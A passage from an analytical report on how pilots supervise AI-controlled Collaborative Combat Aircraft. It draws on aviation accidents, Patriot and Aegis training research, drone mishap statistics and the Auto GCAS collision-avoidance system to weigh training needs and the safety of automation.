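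The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing's design assumption that pilots would recognise the movement of the tail and begin to correct it within about four seconds. Boeing had tested this in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. In a 2012 Boeing simulator test, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee. Any calculation of how long a CCA pilot has to veto a drone's action should use her reaction time measured while other things are going wrong too.

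The easy remedy is to tell pilots what their software does, and the Air Force could do this for rules such as a CCA's minimum altitude. It is harder for a program that has learned its tactics, because its developers can't list every situation in which it will do something odd. Like the Lion Air captain, an AI program's supervisor may therefore not know what the software can do, even if nobody has deliberately left anything out. The main difference is that the captain was aboard the aircraft MCAS was pushing nose-down against his inputs, whereas a pilot can often abandon a drone that misbehaves.

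### Qantas 72

On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings. The Airbus A330's flight control computers were supposed to filter out brief errors. When a reading suddenly jumped, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds before checking again. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the computers would accept a second false reading if it arrived at the end of that period. One did, and the computers pushed the nose down hard to correct a stall that wasn't happening. People who weren't wearing seat belts hit the ceiling.

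The captain was already flying by hand because the autopilot had disconnected, but his stick commands still went through the flight control computers before reaching the tail. He pulled back, and at first nothing happened, but then the aircraft responded and he levelled it. Less than three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, less severely, and he corrected that too. The crew couldn't clear the fault messages or be sure that it wouldn't happen a third time. They flew to the nearest suitable airport, at Learmonth, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, but nobody died.

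This is good evidence that people can supervise a failure they have never seen and don't understand. To get everybody to the ground, the captain had to recognise that the aircraft was doing something wrong, which he could see and feel, and stop relying on the systems he suspected. He could do this without knowing about the 1.2-second rule. The F-22 pilot would have no such physical cues if the drone forty kilometres away dived.

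The captain's reactions didn't prevent either dive, and the first caused most of the injuries. According to the Bureau, that dive was close to the worst this flaw could produce, so the design of the computers helped to limit the dive. The crew's most valuable decisions, such as where and how to land, were ones they had minutes to make.

### The first crash of a CCA

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A, the prototype of the FQ-42, crashed shortly after takeoff from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an error in the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and flights resumed by May 21. The production contracts followed in June.

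The error came from the autopilot, not from what people usually call the AI pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot is part of the flight software, which is separate from the mission software. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as a new, high-performance design for the prototype.

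The case for supervising by command assumes that the pilot can leave this layer alone. The crash shows that this layer can fail too, but not that the pilot should watch it. A drone falling at 20 metres a second from 100 metres above the runway would hit the ground in five seconds. A pilot who is already watching needs about that long to respond, not counting any delay on the radio link. General Atomics did not say whether an operator tried to intervene. Probably only the engineers who found the fault afterwards could have prevented the crash, by finding it earlier.

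Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* reports that Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response showed the service was right to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. He has a point, since the aircraft lost was an uncrewed prototype and the correction can go into every later aircraft. But one fault in shared software stopped test flights of the whole type for about six weeks. In a war, an air force facing the same fault could have to choose between grounding its drones and flying them anyway. A CCA's weight and balance change as it burns fuel and fires missiles, so this calculation has to work in combat as well as on takeoff.

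### Why accident files can't give a success rate

These cases overrepresent people's failures to catch a machine's errors, so they don't show that people usually fail. Investigators write long reports about aircraft that crash, but if a pilot notices the error and corrects it, there may be no report at all.

Accident files, however detailed, can't show what share of automation errors pilots catch, because they cover only the errors pilots missed. Two fleets could each lose ten aircraft a year to automation errors even if pilots caught 990 of 1,000 dangerous errors (99 per cent) in the first and 10 of 20 (half) in the second. Without pilots, the first fleet would lose another 990 aircraft a year and the second another 10.

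Accident records leave out the flights that crews saved, but some of these are known. The BEA studied 13 earlier flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, much as Air France 447 did, and none crashed. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same MCAS fault in the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the stabilizer trim motor and flew on to Jakarta. Nine days after the Eielson crash, another F-35 from the base had similar trouble with ice and landed safely.

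*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), by Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, estimates how often pilots handle malfunctions compared with how often human error contributes to accidents. Airliners made about 244 million flights between 2007 and 2016, with 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80 per cent of these, it played a part in about 310. An earlier study had found that pilots deal with some equipment malfunction on about 20 per cent of normal flights. That comes to almost 49 million flights, or roughly 157,000 for every accident involving human error. Many of the malfunctions had nothing to do with automation, and most were probably minor, so this ratio greatly exaggerates how many accidents pilots prevented. But even if only one in 10,000 would otherwise have led to an accident, pilots prevented about 16 accidents for each one they contributed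 to.

Missing records can also make automation look safer than it is. Hawley heard anecdotes that Patriot crews using automatic mode nearly shot down friendly aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War. No such shootdown happened, and the Army took the war as proof that it could trust the system. It reduced its crews' experience and training before the next war. The Lion Air crew who coped with MCAS didn't record everything they had seen and done, so neither the mechanics nor the next day's pilots learned how serious the fault was.

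Military secrecy leaves further gaps. After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually sets up a safety board and an accident board. Aerossurance points out that the Air Force doesn't release the safety board's report, so the public has to rely on the accident board's. The Air Force can also use the accident board's evidence in lawsuits and disciplinary cases, so witnesses may be less candid with that board.

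Any comparison also needs a record of what people do without the automation. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the US lost an F-16 near Iran on December 4, 2026, probably to fire from another American fighter. If investigators confirm this, it will show that fighter crews still misidentify friendly aircraft, though it is too early to know what part, if any, automation played.

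The Air Force could collect much better evidence from its CCAs. It could log every veto, correction and missed warning, including those on uneventful flights, then rerun each one in a simulator to see what would have happened if the pilot had done nothing. The simulator would sometimes be wrong, as the Eglin landing shows, but the Air Force could still use the reruns to estimate how often its supervisors rescue a drone and how often they overrule a correct decision. It can't estimate either rate from crash reports.

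## How long a supervisor must train, and for what

Several people in these accidents, including the Patriot crews and the Air France co-pilots, had passed their courses without practising the skills they later needed. How long a CCA pilot must train depends on which skills she needs, and flying is only one of them.

### Flying, commanding and knowing how the software fails

Flying means controlling an aircraft by hand, while a mission commander decides what to attack, which aircraft to send and when to leave. A supervisor also has to know which situations make the automation fail, what the first signs of failure are and which of her controls will still work.

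When an AI flies the pilot's own jet, she gets less practice at flying but may suddenly have to take over if the AI disconnects. The F-22 pilot with two drones doesn't have this problem, because she still flies her own jet and can't fly the drones by hand. Both pilots get plenty of practice at command but little at handling the software's failures, because good software seldom fails. If a drone makes 20 decisions a flight and gets one in 1,000 wrong, a pilot who flies with it twice a week will meet a mistake about once every six months, and she may not notice it.

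Yet catching those failures is the main reason for having a supervisor. Unlike a pilot who flies by hand, a supervisor must know the program's weaknesses to add much to what it does alone. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) therefore argues that automation changes training requirements instead of reducing them, and often makes the job harder to prepare for.

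Automation can also hinder learning. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who thought "smart" technology could hide the information experts rely on, slow down beginners and teach people to wait for the machine's answer. A pilot who has only seen the label "hostile" may never learn to identify a contact from its speed, height and radar returns. Today's F-22 pilots learned to do this before they had drones, but their successors may not. Hawley and colleagues left open whether trainees should start on less automated equipment.

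### What was wrong with the drills

The Army began researching this in 2004, after the Patriot shootdowns, when the general commanding Fort Bliss, Texas, became worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Researchers spent most of that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

They found that training consisted largely of rehearsing fixed routines. Drills work well for setting up a launcher, because the steps always come in the same order, but an air battle has no set order. A trainee could pass a test on every task and still be "clueless" about how to fight a battle. An Army board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

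Courses also ended on a fixed date, whether or not everyone had reached the standard. In their units, soldiers often practised without an expert to tell them why a decision was good or bad. After about three runs through the same scenario, they recognised it and played to beat it.

Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to have two kinds of expertise. Routine expertise covers normal operations. Adaptive expertise is the ability to recognise that a situation is abnormal and work out what to do. It depends on routine expertise, so an air force can't save time by leaving out routine training.

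The Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agreed but warned against just copying the surprises of the last war, since crews would learn those as one more drill. If the F-22 pilot meets a friendly jet with broken identification equipment in ten exercises, she will get good at spotting that problem. To learn to doubt the label in general, she also needs to face decoys, stale data and two drones that disagree.

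They also wanted developers to be "brutally honest" about where their automation was unreliable, so that operators could trust it in some situations and doubt it in others. But they weren't sure that even well-prepared operators could manage this.

In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) asked 29 Patriot soldiers, trainers and evaluators what most endangered a mission. The soldiers ranked eight problems, with 8 as the worst. Not fully understanding how the system works ranked worst, averaging 6.9. Automation bias averaged only 3.0, because most of the soldiers thought the Army's warnings about friendly fire had dealt with it. The warrant officers who specialise in Patriot were more worried about it. The groups were too small for a firm comparison, but people who don't understand a system well may also fail to notice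 when they are trusting it too much.

The soldiers had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployment. They said they needed significant training after certification to learn what the system's behaviour meant, particularly in adverse conditions. Staying alert through a long, quiet watch was also hard to practise before deployment, because crews seldom stood such watches at home.

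### How many hours

Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an "entry-level expert" at any complex activity. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. The practice has to be deliberate, meaning that a coach watches, explains mistakes and sets the next exercise.

They then compared the Army's training times with those for two similar jobs. The table also shows how long an Air Force fighter pilot takes to become ready for missions, according to GAO's *Military Pilots* (2018).

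| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer, mid-2000s | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator, mid-2000s | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer, mid-2000s | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for high-altitude routes, mid-2000s | 28 to 40 months |
| US Air Force fighter pilot, 2018 | About 2 years |

The American operators' training times look even worse because enlisted operators spent more than half of their initial course on maintenance. The Israelis also took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed one automatically came off alert duty.

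These comparisons give good reason to think eight months was too short, but they don't show how long is enough. The Israeli total includes time in a unit between courses. Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for the Israeli crews, and they don't claim that either comparison gives the right answer. The 5,000-hour figure comes from general research on expertise, not from measurements of people supervising weapons. Fitting 5,000 hours into two years would also take 48 hours a week, without holidays.

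A fighter pilot who practised supervising CCAs four hours a week for 48 weeks a year would get 192 hours a year and need 26 years to reach 5,000, which is longer than any fighter pilot could spend. She might need only 500 hours, or about two and a half years, because she already knows how air battles work. The training time depends heavily on how much of a fighter pilot's knowledge carries over to supervising CCAs, which nobody appears to have measured.

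A simulator can show a pilot a drone's mistakes sooner than real flights can. If she saw two mistakes a year in the air, she would need 50 years to see 100. In a simulator with one mistake in every 20-minute scenario, she could see 100 in about 33 hours. But she would then expect a mistake every time, and might overrule a reliable drone in combat. If only one scenario in ten contained a mistake, she would need 1,000 scenarios and 333 hours. Even if her instructors used each scenario three times, they would have to write more than 300. Software could generate many of these, but someone would still have to check that each mistake was realistic.

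### The same automation in the Army and the Navy

Training also depends on what an organisation tells its people to expect from the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot with Aegis, the air defence system on many US Navy warships. The two are technically similar, and both have similar automatic and semi-automatic modes.

Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode, partly because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond. That guidance, the drills and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War taught crews to react fast and trust the machine. The Navy gave people more of the work. On Aegis, several qualified sailors help identify a contact, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the electronic identification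 equipment might be faulty and advised having as many aircraft as possible look at an unidentified contact.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can bias people towards a machine or away from it. They use the case of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, to show that even people the Navy taught to be sceptical can still fail under stress. However, the manual they quote is from three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

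The same manual also has a rule that if time is short and a contact gives no correct identification reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule would not have helped save the RAF Tornado. A crew can be sceptical of its equipment and still fire if it is instructed to treat silence as proof of hostility.

This comparison can't show which service's approach is safer, because there were so few accidents and because ships and land batteries face different threats. But a CCA manual's default mode could plausibly affect pilots' habits as much as their classroom lessons do. The Navy's use of several people is hard to copy in a single-seat fighter. The F-22 pilot could get a second opinion from her wingman or a radar plane, but only if the procedure allows time for it and she has practised asking.

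After the Vincennes incident, the Navy spent more than ten years studying how to train Aegis crews. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Navy concluded that crews needed to practise making decisions in ambiguous situations, and to practise as a team.

### An AI pilot that was really a person

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested whether small changes in training could help people work with an unreliable AI. Thirty teams of three flew a simulated reconnaissance drone. In each team, two volunteers planned the route and took the photographs. They believed the third member, the pilot, was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room following a script. This let the researchers produce exactly the failures they wanted.

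Every team had a 30-minute slide course and a 40-minute practice mission. Ten teams received ordinary training, and another ten received "coordination training", in which the supposed AI set an example by sending or requesting important information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The last ten received "calibration training". Their slides warned that the AI was still in development and prone to mistakes, and in the practice mission it responded slowly, so the teams had to repeat their messages.

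The teams then flew five 40-minute missions, with failures in the last four. Some were equipment failures, such as a screen losing its flight data. Others were failures of the AI, which misunderstood messages. In the final mission, a simulated cyberattack made the AI head for an enemy location while reporting that it was on course.

Johnson and colleagues found that teams with coordination training were more likely than the ordinary teams to overcome the AI's failures. If the training had made no difference, a gap that large would have appeared by chance only about 2 times in 100. The teams with coordination training also photographed targets more efficiently than the ordinary teams. The researchers had expected calibration training to help with the AI's failures and coordination training to help with the equipment failures, but neither prediction held. No kind of training made a significant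 difference to how well teams handled the equipment failures.

After the fifth mission, teams given calibration training agreed more strongly than the others that they trusted the AI pilot, but they did not overcome a significantly larger share of its failures than the ordinary teams did. A longer questionnaire showed no significant difference in trust. It is also debatable whether the trained teams' trust was calibrated, because it stayed about the same while the AI kept failing, and nobody compared it with how reliable the AI was.

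This suggests that the F-22 pilot needs to be briefed on a drone's weaknesses and also to rehearse what to do about them, such as which question to ask the drone and whom to call. The evidence is modest, because each group faced only 30 AI failures in total and the helpful effect was not the one the researchers had predicted. The volunteers were also the AI's teammates rather than its supervisors, and they could not take over the flying. Still, an air force could easily repeat the test with pilots, since it involves changing only a few slides and one practice mission.

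### Does the supervisor have to be a fighter pilot?

The best-known estimates of what it costs to train a fighter pilot come from *The Relative Cost-Effectiveness of Retaining Versus Accessing Air Force Pilots* (Mattock, Asch and colleagues, 2019), a study for the research organisation RAND. In 2018 dollars, they are $5.6 million for an F-16 pilot, $10.2 million for an F-35A pilot and $10.9 million for an F-22 pilot, as listed in *How much does it cost to train an Air Force pilot* (Hollings, 2023). Hollings also gives $13.2 million for an F-22 pilot, which is the same estimate adjusted for inflation. GAO gives a range of $3 million to $11 million for fighter pilots.

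Drone pilots cost much less to train, at least initially. A contributor to the online pilots' forum thread *Costs of training USAF pilots* quotes GAO as putting initial training at about $65,000 for a drone pilot and an average of about $557,000 for a pilot of crewed aircraft. These figures are older and leave out later training, so they aren't comparable with RAND's multimillion-dollar figures.

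A supervisor who sits in an F-22 has to be a fighter pilot because she must also fly it. An air force can use someone who isn't a fighter pilot only if it puts the supervisor somewhere else, such as in the back seat of another aircraft or on the ground. Andrews's simulated pilot had a much lower workload when she stayed out of the fight, which is a reason to consider moving the supervisor.

A fighter pilot knows what a normal intercept looks like and how friendly aircraft usually behave, which should help her notice when a drone is chasing the wrong aircraft. But her years of practice at the controls don't help with a drone she can't fly by hand. Flying a fighter also doesn't teach her how the drone's software works, and the Patriot soldiers considered that kind of ignorance the worst danger. Air traffic controllers and Patriot crews do demanding supervisory work without being pilots. In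 CAE's experiment, people with almost no flying experience directed four simulated CCAs from a tablet, although using the tablet is easier than judging whether to trust what it shows.

In 2010 the Air Force set up a separate career for drone pilots that never requires them to fly a fighter. At the end of 2013, 42 per cent of its drone pilots were still on loan from crewed aircraft, but by September 2018 only 17 per cent were, according to a GAO report covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine. This suggests that the Air Force could recruit supervisors without fighter experience, but it is weaker evidence about their skill, since drone crews have mostly watched and attacked ground targets, not fought other aircraft.

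A CCA supervisor probably needs a fighter pilot's tactical knowledge more than a fighter pilot's flying skill. To test this, researchers could train battle managers and fighter pilots on the same drones, then count how many planted mistakes each group caught. Marken, Taylor and colleagues (2007) argued in *Absorbing and Developing Qualified Fighter Pilots* that the Air Force should count time in advanced simulators as well as flying hours when judging experience. For supervisors, the number of failures they have handled might be a better measure than either.

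The drone force also shows that people don't always get the training they are supposed to have. In a 2015 GAO review reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, only 35 per cent of pilots in a sample of records from seven Air Force drone units had completed the training for all their missions. A pilot shortage directly caused the shortfall. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* later found that the school for drone crews had been short of instructors since 2016. In the Army, 61 of 73 drone units flew less than half of their minimum training hours in fiscal year 2015, according to GAO. A plan to field 500 CCAs by 2032 could easily face the same problems.

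### What exists for CCA pilots

The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, is working out how to use CCAs. The unit began as a detachment in 2023 and became the equivalent of a full squadron in 2025, according to FLYING's *U.S. Air Force Launches Experimental Operations Unit*. Its members try out tactics in simulators at two centres on the base, then fly real aircraft to check the results, according to ClearanceJobs' *Meet the Air Force's Newest Squadron* (2025).

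In April 2026 the unit flew Anduril's YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in California without test pilots or company engineers at the controls. Its members used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start taxi and takeoff, and send new orders in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Anduril said a handful of maintainers needed only a few days of training. In July the unit took part in another exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to the U.S. Air Force (2026).

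This is good evidence that ordinary service members can operate the aircraft, but they did so from a laptop on the ground, without also flying a fighter. The maintainers' few days of training also don't show how long a supervisor needs, because someone can learn to send an order in an afternoon and still need months to learn to recognise a bad response to it.

The Experimental Operations Unit is writing a "playbook" of tactics, which could form the basis of a course. Its commander, Jensen, said "we are learning by doing" in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. That is sensible for an experimental unit, but it means the first squadrons will have few of the expert coaches that deliberate practice requires.

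Public accounts of the unit's work mention no syllabus, minimum hours or required test for supervisors, which fits the lack of standards Scielzo and Lin noted. Even for the much older Patriot, Drzymala and colleagues found that trainers needed standard measures of supervisory skill. Evaluators mostly recorded outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile and avoided friendly fire. A crew can get a good outcome by luck, or because the machine happened to be right, so a CCA test should also record what the supervisor noticed and why she accepted the drone's decision.

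Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020) work on training for the US Navy. In *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*, they expect people who team up with uncrewed aircraft to need new skills in communicating with the machine, judging how far to trust it, and taking on or shedding work. They also note that armed forces often develop uncrewed systems before fully understanding how they will use them. That makes it hard to write a course in these skills early, but waiting for settled tactics would leave the first pilots without one.

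### When the software changes

A pilot can lose a skill by not using it. A supervisor's knowledge of how her drones fail can also go out of date with a single software update, even if she practises every day. Suppose she has learned that the drones confuse two types of aircraft when they see them from behind. An update fixes this but makes the drones worse at judging contacts near the coast. If she relies on her experience, she may doubt the drones when they correctly identify those aircraft from behind and trust them too much near the coast.

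Carmakers already change the software in cars after people have bought them. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars in the United States because drivers could misuse the automated steering, and sent out an update with more warnings. Drivers could read a summary of the changes, but they didn't have to, and nobody tested them on it. Kahn and colleagues compare this with Boeing's failure to tell pilots properly about MCAS, and suggest that organisations may need to requalify users when a system changes.

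Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems, including ones that might be less capable. A CCA pilot could make the same mistake within one flight, since the YFQ-44A has already switched between two companies' programs in the air. The display should clearly show which program is in control, but she also has to remember how the two programs' weaknesses differ.

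After each update, engineers could run the old and new software through the same 1,000 simulated scenarios and pick out those in which the drone behaved differently. She would practise only these, because retraining from the beginning every time would be impractical. Thirty such scenarios would take ten hours at 20 minutes each. At that rate, four updates a year would take 40 hours, or 80 if she had to keep up with two companies' programs. She could just about fit this into 192 hours of practice a year, but 80 hours would take up more than 40 per cent of that time. The method would also miss any change that appeared only outside the 1,000 scenarios.

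The update that corrected the YFQ-42A's weight calculation made the aircraft safer without changing any judgement the pilot has to make, so it would have been foolish to delay it until every pilot had retrained. A change to how the drone decides that a contact is hostile would affect those judgements. The Air Force could install it at once for training flights and let pilots use it in combat only after they had practised with it. In a war, commanders would sometimes have to decide whether to use a better program before their pilots knew it.

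## Whether removing the human is safer or cheaper

An air force that stopped supervising its drones in flight wouldn't have to train supervisors or retrain them after each update. Critics of supervision think it might also lose fewer aircraft. But "removing the human" can mean either taking the pilot out of the aircraft, which someone may still fly by radio, or letting the software act alone. The dispute is about the second meaning, but nearly all the publicly available figures are for aircraft with no pilot aboard.

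### The Predator and Reaper record

The MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper have the best-documented accident record of any armed drones. A pilot and a sensor operator control each drone from a ground station, using a satellite link when it is far away. Their record can therefore show how moving the pilot to the ground affects accidents, but not how removing the pilot would.

The usual measure of aircraft safety is the mishap rate, the number of serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The US military's most serious category, Class A, currently covers accidents that kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft or cost at least $2.5 million. *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013) gives lifetime rates of 7.58 for the Predator and 4.58 for the Reaper.

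The Air Force's uncrewed aircraft have since become safer, but they still crash more often than its crewed ones. In fiscal year 2021 they had 1.96 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 0.94 for crewed aircraft, according to Air Force Times' *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021, Air Force says* (2022). In fiscal year 2023 the rates were 2.91 and 1.18, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024).

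The rise comes from very few accidents. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) lists six uncrewed Class A mishaps in 2021 and nine in 2023. Together with the rates, these counts imply roughly 300,000 flight hours in each year, so three extra accidents explain the whole increase. There were seven mishaps in 2024 and three in 2025 by August. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports that the Air Force's overall accident rate in the first months of fiscal 2026 was its lowest of the decade, but that rate combines crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

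Comparing rates in a single year is also unfair to newer aircraft, because mishap rates usually fall as engineers fix faults and crews gain experience. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) therefore compares the Reaper with crewed aircraft at the same stage of service. The table gives each type's Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, counted from its introduction.

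| Aircraft | After 100,000 hours | After 225,000 hours | After 1.14 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | 11.5 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| F-16 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| F-15 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| A-10 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| F-22 | 6.4 | 5.8 | Not yet reached |

By this measure, the Reaper did about as well as the F-15 and A-10 and much better than the F-16. But those three are 1970s designs, while the Reaper had newer technology and followed the Predator. The Reaper also spends much of its time circling slowly, while fighter pilots practise dogfights. The F-22, a more modern fighter, did better than the Reaper at both points where the two can be compared.

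A new CCA could easily start with a rate closer to 10 than to 3 per 100,000 flight hours. If 500 of them each flew 100 hours a year at a rate of 10, the Air Force would have about five serious accidents a year. The Air Force's Class A statistics exclude aircraft shot down by an enemy. They might also omit an attack on a friendly aircraft, the worst thing a CCA could do, because a drone that landed safely afterward would not have had a flying accident.

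### How the share of human error misleads

Removing people sounds like the obvious remedy if they cause most drone accidents. *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the 30 Class A mishaps that Air Force Predators had between 1997 and 2006. It attributed 6 of the first 15 mainly to operator error, and 12 of the last 15.

But the share of mishaps caused by people can rise just because the machine breaks down less often. If a drone's mishap rate falls from 20 to 6 per 100,000 hours while the human share rises from 25 to 80 per cent, the rate of mishaps caused by people hardly changes, going from 5 to 4.8 per 100,000 hours. The table shows this hypothetical case alongside the real Predator figures.

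| | Mishaps per 100,000 hours | Share due to operator error | Operator-error mishaps per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, before | 20 | 25% | 5.0 |
| Illustration, after | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| Predator, 1997–2003 | 23 | 40% | 9.2 |
| Predator, 2004–2006 | Just under 11 | 80% | Just under 8.8 |

Predator operators were therefore causing accidents at about the same rate as before, while accidents from other causes had fallen from about 14 per 100,000 hours to about 2. (One chart in the study counts nine early operator-related accidents instead of six, which would mean the operator-error rate fell by about a third.) The Air Force was also training many more crews, and the new ones had less experience. Early Predator pilots had usually completed at least two tours in another aircraft, but by 2006 the average was one.

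Analysts also disagree about what counts as human error. Nullmeyer and colleagues cite one review that blamed people for 17 per cent of military drone accidents and another, published a year later, that found human causes in 68 per cent. Classifying accidents is difficult partly because bad design causes people to make mistakes. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) reports that a Predator pilot had to go through four menus to switch off the autopilot, which took about seven seconds, and the flight controls had no effect until it was off. The key sequence for the drone's lights was almost the same as the one that cut off its engine. An investigator could blame the pilot for pressing the wrong keys, but changing the keys would be much cheaper than replacing the pilot with software.

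Taranto's study supports this emphasis on the controls. He examined 88 Predator and Reaper mishaps from 2006 to 2011 in which human error played a part. The two aircraft fly differently, but crews operate both from the same type of ground station. Taranto found almost no difference between them in the kinds of error, and suggested basing standards for human performance on the ground station rather than the aircraft. He had no second type of ground station to compare, so the evidence is indirect. Because he selected only mishaps involving human error, the study also can't show how often crews made mistakes or how many accidents they prevented.

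Moving the pilot to the ground creates some new errors. A pilot in the cockpit may feel the aircraft shake as it approaches a stall, but a remote pilot has to notice it on a screen. Jaussi and Hoffmann describe a Reaper crash in which the pilot concentrated on a checklist for handing over control and missed the signs that the drone was slowing and stalling. Software that prevented stalls would have helped, and the Air Force could add it without removing the pilot.

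### When the drone lands itself

Landing allows a more direct comparison of people with automation, because some military drones have landed automatically while similar ones needed a pilot. The US Army's Hunter and the Navy's Pioneer relied on a pilot who watched the drone from the ground and steered it with a handheld controller, much like a model aircraft. When the drone flew towards the pilot, left and right were reversed. The Army's smaller Shadow took off from a launcher and used an automatic landing system.

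Williams found that human factors played a part in 47 per cent of the Hunter's accidents but only 21 per cent of the Shadow's. The Shadow's automated landing system also caused accidents, so the lower percentage does not by itself show that automation made the aircraft safer.

| Drone | How it landed | Accidents studied | Accidents blamed on the pilot's landing or the landing system | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
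| Pioneer | By hand | 239 | 46 | 19% |
| Hunter | By hand | 32 | 7 | 22% |
| Shadow | Automatically | 24 | 6 | 25% |

By this count, landing accounted for about as large a share of accidents with automation as without it. That doesn't mean automatic landing was equally dangerous, because Williams had no figures for the number of landings. If the Hunter and Shadow had each landed 10,000 times, their landing accident rates would have been nearly the same, but if the Shadow had landed 50,000 times to the Hunter's 10,000, its rate would have been less than a fifth of the Hunter's.

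Two Shadow accidents show how automation and its operators can combine to cause a new kind of failure. After a landing-system failure damaged one Shadow, the crew sent it a command to stop its engine. The drone's antenna was broken, so the command never reached it and stayed in the ground station's software. The crew then took control of a second Shadow as it was coming in to land, but they didn't complete the checklist. The ground station sent the second drone the waiting command, its engine stopped, and it crashed.

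Airliners have used automatic landing since the 1960s, and the US Navy approved it for the F/A-18 fleet in 1984. Williams's data are a good reason to count the automation's failures as well as the human errors it prevents, but they cover early systems and are too old and incomplete to show how safe automatic landing is today.

### A system that takes control from the pilot

Auto GCAS, which stops some fighters from flying into the ground, provides much better evidence that software should sometimes overrule a person. Fighter pilots crash undamaged aircraft because they lose consciousness, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on something else. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says such crashes accounted for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

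Engineers first tried warning the pilot. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that a Pentagon safety study in 2005–06 found no change in the rate of these crashes despite numerous warning systems. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. False alarms had also led some pilots to switch the warnings off.

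Auto GCAS uses the jet's navigation system to locate the jet on a digital terrain map. It predicts the jet's path and compares it with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it.

The hardest part was deciding when the system should act. Test pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up when they became uncomfortable, and then rated their anxiety. The engineers concluded that pilots would tolerate an automatic pull-up if it was forceful and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Suppose a jet is descending at 250 metres a second and needs 600 metres of height to recover. It falls 375 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the system should take over between 975 and 600 metres above the ground. Any errors in the map, the sensors or the prediction have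 to fit within that margin.

The system's designers put doing no harm first, not interfering with the mission second, and preventing a collision third. They were therefore willing to miss some crashes to avoid needless interventions. They designed a system that would have prevented up to 98 per cent of past crashes of this kind, according to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*.

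According to slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), Auto GCAS met "fierce resistance" from pilots. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots with experience of the system and found that its ability to avoid false alarms contributed most to their trust. Pilots also trusted it more because it flew the kind of recovery they had learned, and because two arrows on the display moved together as it prepared to act. In a survey, 65 per cent of test pilots said the most automation they would accept for this job was level 7 on Sheridan's scale, at which the computer acts and then tells the operator.

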